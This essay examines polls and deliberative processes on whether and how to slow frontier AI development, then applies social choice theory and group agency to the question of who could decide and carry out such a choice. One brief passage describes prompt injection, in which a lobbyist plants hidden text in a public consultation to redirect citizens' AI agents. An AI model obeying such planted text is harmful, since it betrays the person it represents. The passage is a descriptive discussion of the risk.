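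The most likely cause of the difference between the two polls is that only Quinnipiac attached a condition to its options. Its respondents could say that companies "should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", or should slow down until then. CBS News offered "Stop development" and "Slow down development" with no condition. Similar shares chose slowing down, 47 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll and 43 per cent in the CBS one. But 30 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose stopping, against 12 per cent for CBS, and only 14 per cent chose the current pace, against 37 per cent. Stopping until safety can be evaluated is a much milder demand than stopping unconditionally. Choosing the current pace in Quinnipiac's poll may also have felt like rejecting a safety evaluation.

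Other differences could have contributed. CBS News asked about "A.I. research and development", which includes much harmless science, while Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems". To separate the effects, one pollster would have to give each wording to a random half of the same sample. Still, Quinnipiac's question is closer to Amodei's proposal, which also ties the pace to safety. Supporters can fairly cite the 77 per cent as long as they also state the condition in the question.

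The other three pollsters asked whether AI is moving too fast, not what anyone should do about it. Someone could think it is and still want American companies to keep up with Chinese ones. Among Republicans, 54 per cent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but only 41 per cent told CBS News that companies should stop or slow down. Among Democrats the gap was smaller, at 76 and 68 per cent. Competition with China might explain the difference, though these polls can't show that it does.

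Offering respondents a "not sure" option also affects the results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 16 per cent said they were not sure. A month earlier, Fox News had recorded only 1 per cent as "don't know". Yet Pew's share for "too quickly", 63 per cent, was no lower than Fox's, while its share for "about right" was 19 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for Fox. Some of the people who call the pace about right may have no opinion.

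Questions with only two answers produce the largest majorities. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll in which 77 per cent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The alternative was to go quickly and accept mistakes, which appeals to few people. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. This question is fairer because it includes the best-known reason for speed. Gallup asked in 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred speed with fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure.

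Some questions also combine two proposals. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. People might say yes because they fear superintelligence or because they don't want a data centre nearby.

Making people choose between remedies is a more demanding test. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, the first in a series called the Anthropic Public Record. Respondents picked the three measures they thought would do most to ensure that AI developed in humanity's interest. 47 per cent chose holding companies legally liable for harm, 44 per cent chose putting safety before growth, and 27 per cent chose slowing AI down for safety. Slowing down probably lost some votes to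 putting safety before growth, because the two overlap, and the survey took place long before the September debate. Even so, many people who think AI is moving too fast seem to prefer some other remedy to a slower pace.

### Agreement on the pace, for different reasons

Americans who say that AI is moving too fast often have different dangers in mind from the rogue agents and self-improving AI that worry Amodei. In the Anthropic survey, 64 per cent were worried about job losses, more than about any other harm on a list of 20. When Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers concerned people more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing so on their own.

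The reasons matter for policy. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, talked to Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. A rule that held back new models until evaluators found them controllable would address Amodei's worry, but it would do little for Theusch if the trucks passed the evaluation.

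Opinion within the parties also shifted between spring and autumn. In a poll that ran from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats, 59 per cent of Independents and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By early October the share had risen to 82 per cent among Democrats and 74 per cent among Independents, but fallen to 59 per cent among Republicans. In between, Amodei published his essay and President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". The comparison is rough because the October poll sampled registered voters, and the seven-point fall among Republicans alone could be noise. The growing gap between the parties is harder to dismiss, and it also appears in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent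 of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

### Whether people know enough to have an opinion

Sceptics can use the party figures to argue that people know too little about AI for their answers to mean much. Few Americans have followed how companies train frontier models, so many may take their view from a politician they like. If a presidential remark can shift opinion within weeks, a pollster may be measuring loyalty to the president.

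But majorities of Republicans still said in late September and October that AI was moving too fast, after Trump had said the opposite. In the Anthropic survey, worry about job losses was nearly 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among people with a high school education or less. And the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, who know the technology as well as anyone, want the means to slow it down.

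The objection applies more strongly to answers about particular policies. People can know that they would accept slower progress for more safety without knowing what a limit on computing power would do. The polls therefore seem to be fairly good evidence about people's priorities but poor evidence about particular policies.

### Whom Americans trust to decide

Several pollsters have asked about trust as well as speed, and they found little trust in most of the groups they asked about. In the Anthropic survey, 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 19 per cent trusted state and local government, and 20 per cent each trusted the federal government and international bodies. Independent experts were trusted most, by 43 per cent. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

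In the Anthropic survey, 71 per cent wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI, but in the Fox News poll 63 per cent lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate it properly. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67 per cent of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in government regulation of AI, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither.

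These answers fit Amodei's call for outside evaluators quite well. When Quinnipiac asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", 86 per cent were in favour and 9 per cent opposed. The answers are less encouraging for anyone hoping an international body will give people in Kenya or Brazil a say.

Trust is not quite the same as legitimacy, however. Someone may expect Congress to do a bad job and still think that Congress, rather than a panel of engineers, has the right to decide. Austin argues that a handful of officials have substituted their own preferences for the will of the people they answer to. The poll results support the claim that officials and the public disagree about the pace, but they don't show that Americans would want experts to overrule an elected government.

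### What Claude users around the world told Anthropic

The five polls covered one country, while Anthropic's interviews covered many more but used different questions. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked each of them what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways contrary to what they valued. It adapted its follow-up questions to the replies, and Claude then sorted the transcripts into categories.

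The largest group, 18.8 per cent, mainly wanted to do better work. Another 13.7 per cent wanted personal growth or better health, 13.5 per cent wanted help managing their lives and 11.1 per cent wanted more free time. Only 9.4 per cent mainly wanted to solve a large social problem such as disease or poverty. As concerns, 26.7 per cent mentioned unreliable answers, 22.3 per cent jobs and the economy, 21.9 per cent the loss of human autonomy and 14.7 per cent weak governance. Some 11.7 per cent were concerned that companies restrict AI too much, the opposite of most poll respondents' complaint.

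Attitudes varied by region, though less than one might expect. Claude also rated each transcript for its attitude to AI, and 67 per cent were positive overall, with no country below 60 per cent. About 24 per cent of transcripts from Sub-Saharan Africa were not rated positive, compared with about 35 per cent in North America and 36 per cent in Western Europe. In Sub-Saharan Africa 18 per cent of people voiced no concern, as did 17 per cent in South Asia and 8 per cent in North America. North Americans mentioned weak governance more often than East Asians did (18 per cent compared with 12 per cent), while East Asians talked more about losing the ability to think for themselves.

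Anthropic suggests several explanations for the optimism of people in poorer countries. They may see new technology as a way to improve their circumstances, and AI may not yet have entered many workplaces there. Early adopters also tend to be enthusiasts everywhere. If the second explanation is right, the optimism could fade as AI spreads.

Anthropic interviewed its own customers, so the sample excluded people who had never used AI and probably included few who had tried Claude and disliked it. Although the sample was forty times the size of AP-NORC's, its size doesn't correct for this, because the margin-of-error formula assumes random selection and these people selected themselves. About 38,000 of the interviews, nearly half, came from North America and Western Europe, and only about 2,000 came from Sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic acknowledges that its participants were active users and that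 asking for hopes before fears may have encouraged positive answers.

Anthropic's American survey included people who don't use AI, so it gives some idea of the size and direction of the bias. The roughly 6 per cent of respondents who used AI every day both at work and at home worried less than the general public about every harm listed, and were "markedly less inclined" to say that AI development should slow down or stop. But 74 per cent of them wanted government involvement, compared with 71 per cent of all respondents. Interviews with users are therefore likely to understate support for a slower pace, but may be a reasonable guide to opinion on regulation.

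Using Claude to interpret the answers is a separate problem. Landemore mentions that *The Economist* investigated 25 frontier models and found that their apparent values were often more extreme than those of average respondents in the World Values Survey, and that the models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. A classifier with this tendency could put a Korean answer about duty to one's parents and an American one about early retirement under "financial independence". Anthropic's researchers did notice that East Asian users often linked money to family obligations, but they learned this from reading the quotations rather than from the category.

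Anthropic's interviewer did not ask how fast AI should develop or who should decide. The interviews also don't show what people in China think about the pace, even though the standard argument against an American slowdown is about what China would do.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has organised several forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first, in 2022, was about harassment in virtual reality and drew nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Two later forums were about generative AI.

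In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a community forum on AI, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. They discussed the principles that AI chatbots should reflect (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). The organisers polled them before and after the discussions.

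Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that some of the changes in their opinions were statistically significant and substantial, and that participants in every country rated the event at least 8 out of 10. The result that got into the news was about AI in general. According to *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, 49.8 per cent of the 393 American participants thought beforehand that AI had a positive impact, and more than half thought so afterwards. One or two people could have made that difference, so crossing the halfway mark isn't impressive in itself. The direction of the change is more interesting, because people who learned more about AI in this setting became somewhat more favourable to it. That gives a little support to the view that public worry comes from knowing little about AI.

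The October 2024 forum used the same method in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Landemore writes that each forum had more than 1,000 participants, but Meta lists 887 for this one. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), they discussed two questions about AI agents: how agents and users should interact, and "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?"

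That second question assumes that AI agents should provide such experiences. The forums reached people whom American pollsters never ask, but asked them about product design. An Indian or Nigerian participant could help decide how an agent remembers a user's preferences, but wasn't asked whether companies should be building agents so soon.

### Sponsors who choose the question

Meta had an interest in both the questions and the answers. Rose (2026), who worked on the programme at Meta, argues for more forums of this kind in *Toward Representative AI Governance*. Rose thinks public input makes for better policy, but also says that it will "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". A company that hopes for this can still hold an honest forum, but it is less likely to pay for one where the participants consider whether to halt its main product.

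Groups that want stricter rules sponsor research too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that likely voters prefer required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. Anthropic follows its survey results with its own policy proposals.

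A sponsor can reduce the suspicion this causes. The AI Policy Institute paired most of its policy options with the strongest objection to each, tried several framings of some questions and published the full wording. Readers can then judge the questions for themselves, which some news reports of polls don't let them do. Comparing results with other pollsters also helps. AP-NORC, Pew and Fox News, which are not campaigning for a slowdown, all found majorities who think AI is moving too fast.

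Neither remedy works for questions that no one has paid to ask. Organizers could hold a forum on Amodei's proposal, where people from several countries would hear the case for and against a slower pace, including the argument about China, and poll the participants before and after. Meta and Stanford have already shown that the format works in at least nine countries. Governments or foundations could sponsor such a forum if companies won't.

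### Wanting a slowdown and using AI anyway

A last objection is that people don't behave as though AI were moving too fast. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June. Economists often trust what people do over what they tell a pollster, and on that view, growing use of AI shows that the public favors speed.

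Purchases are a poor guide to how people want AI to be developed. One person who cancels a subscription loses a useful tool and has no noticeable effect on how fast OpenAI or Anthropic trains its next model. Similarly, a commuter can sit in traffic every morning and sincerely support a congestion charge, because the charge would apply to everyone else as well. People can also use this year's chatbot while wanting next year's to arrive later.

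The objection does show that people can tell a pollster they want to slow down without having to give anything up. The Harris question mentioned delayed breakthroughs, but not which ones. When Anthropic surveyed Americans about their top three hopes for AI, 48 per cent chose curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's, far more than chose anything else. Some of them presumably also think that AI is moving too fast. If a pollster told them that a slower pace would delay an Alzheimer's treatment by two years, support for slowing down might well fall. But it might hold up if the same question also included a figure for the risk of catastrophe.

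Voting comes closer to a real choice, because it can help bring about a law that binds everyone. But in an election such as the November 2026 midterms, people vote on AI together with taxes, abortion and everything else a candidate stands for. The many people who trusted neither party on AI had no obvious way to express that by voting for one of them.

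## Turning many views into one decision

Even after a perfect poll of everyone entitled to a say over AI, someone would still have to choose a rule for combining the answers, and different reasonable rules can turn the same answers into different decisions.

### A vote that goes round in circles

Suppose voters form three equal blocs and have three options for frontier AI: develop it as fast as possible, pace its development, or ban further development.

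| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Race | Pace | Ban |
| B | Pace | Ban | Race |
| C | Ban | Race | Pace |

Blocs A and C prefer racing to pacing, A and B prefer pacing to banning, and B and C prefer banning to racing. Each majority is two to one, so whichever policy the group adopts, two thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

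The chair of the meeting can exploit the cycle by choosing the order of the votes. If members vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. A chair who wants pacing can hold the first vote between racing and banning, then truthfully report that pacing won a majority.

The cycle arises because bloc C ranks pacing last, and its members might do so because they think slowing down would give up the lead to China without removing the danger. If they ranked it second, pacing would beat both alternatives by two to one. Majority voting can't produce a cycle if everyone places the options along the same scale and likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. If American opinion fits this pattern, slowing down would probably win, since the middle respondent in both the CBS News and Quinnipiac polls chose it. But neither pollster asked for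 second choices, so nobody knows how many Americans belong in bloc C.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about all rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. He asked such a rule to meet five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the voters have.
- It always produces a ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
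- No single voter's preferences always prevail.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how voters rank those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and at least two voters, no rule meets all five conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, this means Condorcet's paradox is not a fault of one voting method alone.

Majority voting on pairs fails because it can produce cycles. A points system avoids cycles but breaks the last condition. Suppose each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three voters rank racing first, pacing second and a ban last, while two rank pacing first, a ban second and racing last. Pacing wins with 7 points to 6 for racing and 2 for the ban. If the organisers take the ban off the ballot, racing beats pacing by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind.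 Supporters of pacing would therefore gain from keeping a ban on the ballot, even though it is nobody's first choice.

The theorem is compatible with meaningful group decisions. A group can use any of these rules if it accepts that rule's defect, which may rarely show up. When opinions fit on a single scale, majority voting works well. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone, so it doesn't cover voting in proportion to stakes.

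### Majorities that contradict themselves

Groups often have to give reasons for a decision, which creates another difficulty. Suppose a committee of three must advise whether to stop training frontier models. Each member would favour stopping only if the risk is too high and rivals would stop too.

| Member | Is the risk too high? | Would rivals stop too? | Should we stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
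| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member is consistent, the majority accepts both conditions for stopping and then votes against stopping. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is general. No procedure can guarantee that a group will reach a consistent judgement on every statement if it must accept any consistent set of individual views, count all members equally, and settle each statement in the same way, using only members' views on that statement. A sequel with the same main title compares this theorem with Arrow's and concludes that they are related but not identical.

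The committee can avoid this problem by relaxing one of the requirements. It could vote only on the two conditions and derive its conclusion from the results, but it would then recommend a stop that two of its three members oppose. It could vote only on the conclusion, but then it couldn't explain its advice, because Ben and Chloe reject the stop for incompatible reasons. It could also let safety evaluators judge the risk and diplomats judge the rivals, but then members' votes would no longer count equally on every question.

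List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting avoids this problem whenever members can line up so that, for every statement, those who accept it stand on one side and those who reject it on the other. If Chloe also doubted that rivals would stop, the three could line up this way, with Ben in the middle, and the majority's views would match his.

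Amara, Ben and Chloe's disagreement resembles the one over the September call, because many people's support for a slowdown depends on what China would do. A pollster who asked only about the risk could find that most people are worried, while another who asked only about stopping could find that most oppose it. Both findings could be accurate, and each side could claim majority support.

### Collective Constitutional AI

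In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco research organisation, tried to turn the views of about 1,000 Americans into rules for a chatbot. They used *Constitutional AI*, a method of training a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called its constitution. The invitation to participants, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces, was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The process had six steps, as Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe it:

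1. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements in Polis, an online platform, beginning with 21 that the researchers had written. After 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
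3. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive, unintelligible and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way of reporting anything.
4. Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers kept the statements with the best combined support from both.
5. They merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."
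6. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same.

Step 4 combines the many views into one list. Each statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other group that agrees. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would have 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.57 and the statement is left out, even though more than 80 per cent of all participants would agree with it.

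Members of the smaller group could keep out a statement that most participants liked, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) understates their protection when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The description does fit minorities too small or scattered for the software to identify as a group.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution emphasized objectivity, clear answers and adapting to people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. A model trained on the public constitution scored almost the same as one trained on Anthropic's on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless the two were. On a standard test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. When the researchers asked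 whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

The public's model was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American political opinion, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give political opinions more often. Participants had asked for impartiality, so they may have wanted a model that reflected their political opinions less closely.

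The researchers avoided Arrow's problem because they didn't ask participants to rank anything. Each principle entered the constitution separately, which left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input. Asking about each principle separately can work for deciding how a chatbot should behave, but it wouldn't settle the choice between racing, pacing and banning, because a group can adopt only one of them.

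### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defines a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides transparently. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. The suggested questions were about model behaviour, such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice. OpenAI did not intend the results to bind it.

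The teams ran into several difficulties that theorists had described. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. People the teams recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. In every session, one team, Collective Dialogues, found a small group who felt strongly that AI assistants should never refuse certain questions. Majority voting produced outcomes that this group strongly disliked.

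The teams tried different remedies:

- Collective Dialogues looked for guidelines with support across divided groups. All of those it developed with Americans, including guidelines on vaccine information, had over 72 per cent support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike.
- Inclusive.AI let participants spread voting tokens over several statements to show how strongly they felt.
- Generative Social Choice produced a short list of positions that represented the range of opinion, instead of a single answer. This is honest about disagreement, but a government that has to set one pace for AI can't adopt several positions at once.

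OpenAI then set up a team to use public input in its own models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

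Landemore, who advised the 2023 programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. She also points out that Anthropic wrote its January 2026 constitution for Claude with a small internal team, the model itself and a few outside experts. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's investments.

### How much power these procedures transfer

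*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) provides a scale for how much of a decision an organisation hands over to a democratic process.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the organisation, which chooses when to ask and what about |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the organisation uses a predetermined procedure to change or veto it |
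| 3 | Produces a decision that binds the organisation, if it is feasible |
| 4 | Does the same whenever certain conditions arise, because the organisation has committed itself in advance |
| 5 | Also controls when and how such decisions take place |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI between Levels 0 and 1. OpenAI's 2025 exercise seems to belong at Level 1, since internal reviewers made the final decisions. Level 4 exists in the industry, but within a very small remit. Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions about particular posts.

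A higher level isn't always better, especially when AI does the combining. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a people has no single will that the right tool could measure. It can only be represented more or less reasonably, and each representation depends on someone's choice of method. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer interviews one citizen and then decides who will run the country. They think that groups should use AI summaries to find common ground and reconsider their own views, but that the summaries should never bind anyone.

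A process can follow this advice and still move beyond Level 1, because a group can use AI to draft a text and then take a binding vote on it. The Collective Dialogues team found that the public still saw a process as trustworthy and legitimate when it combined AI with human steps such as a final vote.

### Collective choices before a model exists

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided by themselves to build a model, then consulted people about how it should behave. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies earlier points at which stakeholders, including the general public, could take part. The first is the decision whether to develop a system for a given purpose at all. Later ones cover the training data, its labels, the model's design and the goals of training. A decision to pace AI would fit best at the first point, where neither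 company has asked for the public's views.

They also match such decisions to problems studied in *social choice theory*, the field that Arrow's theorem helped to found. In some, voters choose a set of winners; in others, they divide a fixed total; and in others, their votes serve as evidence about a fact. Developers could then pick a known rule and know its defects in advance.

Bachmann and colleagues' framework is conceptual, and they don't test any procedure with real people. They recognise that some stakeholders may deserve more weight than others at a given stage. They want those weights decided democratically too, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would still have to choose the council, which brings back Whelan's boundary problem.

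### AI agents that stand in for people

Few people have time to deliberate about every stage of building a model. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could deliberate for them. In their system, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, an agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. Another agent drafts the policy.

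The researchers first had agents write rules for swarms of AI agents on behalf of simulated people. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, so the researchers switched to a task with built-in conflict, in which the agents divided a budget among four priorities. The researchers scored each simulated person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted. The score was 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. Someone who wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and got 25 for each priority, would score 80.

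In 5,947 discussions, simulated people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Agents also had more influence if they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the four other models, or if they spoke later, much as an option has an advantage if it enters the voting last. If a government used such a system, people with better software and more skill at instructing it could have more power than others.

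In the last experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of taking part. On average, they gave 7.6 out of 10 to joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 to sending an agent and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. They thought sending an agent was about as fair as joining in. But one participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled", and 80 per cent were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

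These ratings are encouraging, but every other member of the discussions was an AI agent, even when the participant joined in person. The experiment therefore shows how people feel about having an AI representative, but not whether a group of real people who disagree would accept the budget their agents negotiated.

Outsiders could also interfere with citizens' AI agents. The thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text that makes a model depart from its instructions. A lobbyist might hide such text in a submission to a public consultation, knowing that thousands of citizens' agents would read it.

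### Landemore's three-tier proposal

Landemore wants a worldwide process that produces a usable result quickly and improves it if there is time. It has three tiers:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a short draft that much of humanity could endorse. The organisers could also report results by region, to show where people disagree.
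2. People from around the world would discuss the draft with one another online, in real time, with AI facilitators. They could correct it or replace parts of it.
3. Countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The result would be a global constitution for AI that no court could enforce. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which campaigners and governments still invoke even though many states violate it. She also expects that those who refuse to take part would face consequences, such as exclusion from joint safety research.

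The most obvious objection is that chatbot users don't represent humanity. Landemore agrees that this would limit the draft's legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of throwing the documents away. But in many countries the correction took more than a century. If AI changes as fast as Landemore fears, decisions based on the first draft could be hard to reverse by the time the assemblies meet. The bias also matters for the September debate, because heavy users of AI are less inclined than other people to want a slowdown. The organisers could reduce the problem by interviewing a random sample of people without chatbot accounts, by telephone or in person, before publishing the first draft.

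Biased models are a harder problem. Landemore accepts that a model could distort the world's answers to fit the values of one narrow culture. She suggests having several models debate the draft, so that people can inspect a record of their disagreements, and using tools that examine a model's internal workings. She relies most on the people in the second tier to catch what the models miss.

She is right not to rely too much on the debate between models. Anthis and colleagues cite research where agents with assigned political positions drifted back towards the model's own leanings as they argued, and other work where groups of agents developed biases that none of them had alone. AI mediation among real people has a better record. According to *Agora* (2026), participants in an experiment by Tessler and colleagues often preferred an AI's statement of their common ground to a human mediator's.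 That is a reason to move to the second tier quickly. Publishing the anonymised first-tier answers, as Huang and colleagues did with their data, would also let others try to reproduce the draft.

Landemore's proposal also gives a lot of control to the companies whose conduct is in question. They would own the channel and run the models, and they could stop whenever they liked. She answers that no government or international body has ever had two-way contact with so many people, and that the third tier would move control away from the companies. Governments would provide funding, official status and a commitment to act on the results, and the United Nations would convene the global assembly.

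This answer depends on governments doing what they agreed to do after the companies have published a draft that suits them. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes a firmer arrangement, in which the public in each jurisdiction would help write a constitution for AI and the law would require developers to use it in training every frontier model that operates there. Companies would no longer have the final say, but a legislature would have to be willing to pass the law, and each country would have its own rules instead of a shared text. In the meantime, companies could commit to Level 2 before the consultation starts and let an independent body write the questions.

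The first tier would probably not settle the question of pace, because a draft that most of the world can endorse will tend to leave out divisive choices, as Anthropic's public constitution did. The assemblies would then have to choose between racing, pacing and banning, and their members could form the same three blocs as the voters in the table. Deliberation might help even if nobody changed their first choice, because members who came to place the options on a single scale could vote without a cycle. In case deliberation doesn't produce that agreement, the organisers should publish the voting rule and the order of the votes before the members meet.

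## Finding who can carry the decision out

A worldwide assembly could vote to slow AI training, under a voting rule its members accepted in advance, but it would have no computers to switch off and no inspectors to send. Someone else would have to carry out the decision, and most of the groups that people mean by "we" could not do it.

### What makes a group able to act

List and Pettit, who proved the theorem about inconsistent majorities, also asked when a group is an agent in its own right. Their book *Group Agency* (2011) begins with a simpler agent, a small robot on a table of cylinders. The robot registers which cylinders have fallen over, has the goal of keeping them upright, and can set them up again. Any agent likewise needs a picture of the world, goals for how it should be, and the ability to act on both.

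People form a *group agent* when they organise themselves so that the group as a whole meets these conditions. The group's picture and goals have to be consistent, which is hard for committees. If Amara, Ben and Chloe's committee accepts that the risk is too high and that rivals would stop, but then votes against stopping, its staff won't know what to tell anyone. List and Pettit think a group needs a way to notice and repair such contradictions, even if this sometimes leaves it with a judgement that most members would have voted against.

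They add three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand the options and get evidence about them, and control which option it takes. Nearly every candidate for Amodei's "we" faces such a choice, but far fewer control which option they take.

### From one company to all of humanity

A frontier company can clearly carry out the decision. It has staff who measure what its models can do, plans and budgets that set out its goals, and engineers who follow their managers' instructions.

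A board can have the legal power to decide for a company and still be unable to enforce its decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back in the job within five days.

A state can also carry out a decision, though with more internal disagreement. The President and members of Congress can want opposite things, as they did over AI in the autumn of 2026, but a constitution settles whose decision counts on which matter. The European Union can act like a state here, although it is not one. Amodei's essay of 12 September does not mention Europe, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that EU law has bound the developers of the riskiest general-purpose models since August 2025. These developers must run and document adversarial tests, reduce large-scale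 risks, protect the models against intruders and report serious incidents.

"The industry" is several group agents that talk to one another. The Frontier Model Forum, which some of the largest companies founded in 2023, helps them share safety research, but it can't order a member to stop training. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes an interview in which Altman said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside. Doing so would be a step towards a group agent, but the companies would also need a way to settle disputes and to deal with a member that defied the group's decision.

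"The democracies" are in a similar position. Their leaders can sign a joint declaration at a summit, but each government then decides whether to carry it out. A group of governments could in principle go further and create an authority over computing power whose decisions bind them all, as six European states did in 1951 with the High Authority for coal and steel.

Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that such a coalition would still be too small, because the risks also affect countries outside it. It proposes giving a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them. Such a body would have a better claim to speak for Kenyans than a coalition of rich democracies would. But it could inspect data centres in the United States or China only if those governments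 let it in, so at least at first it would have more legitimacy than the coalition but less control.

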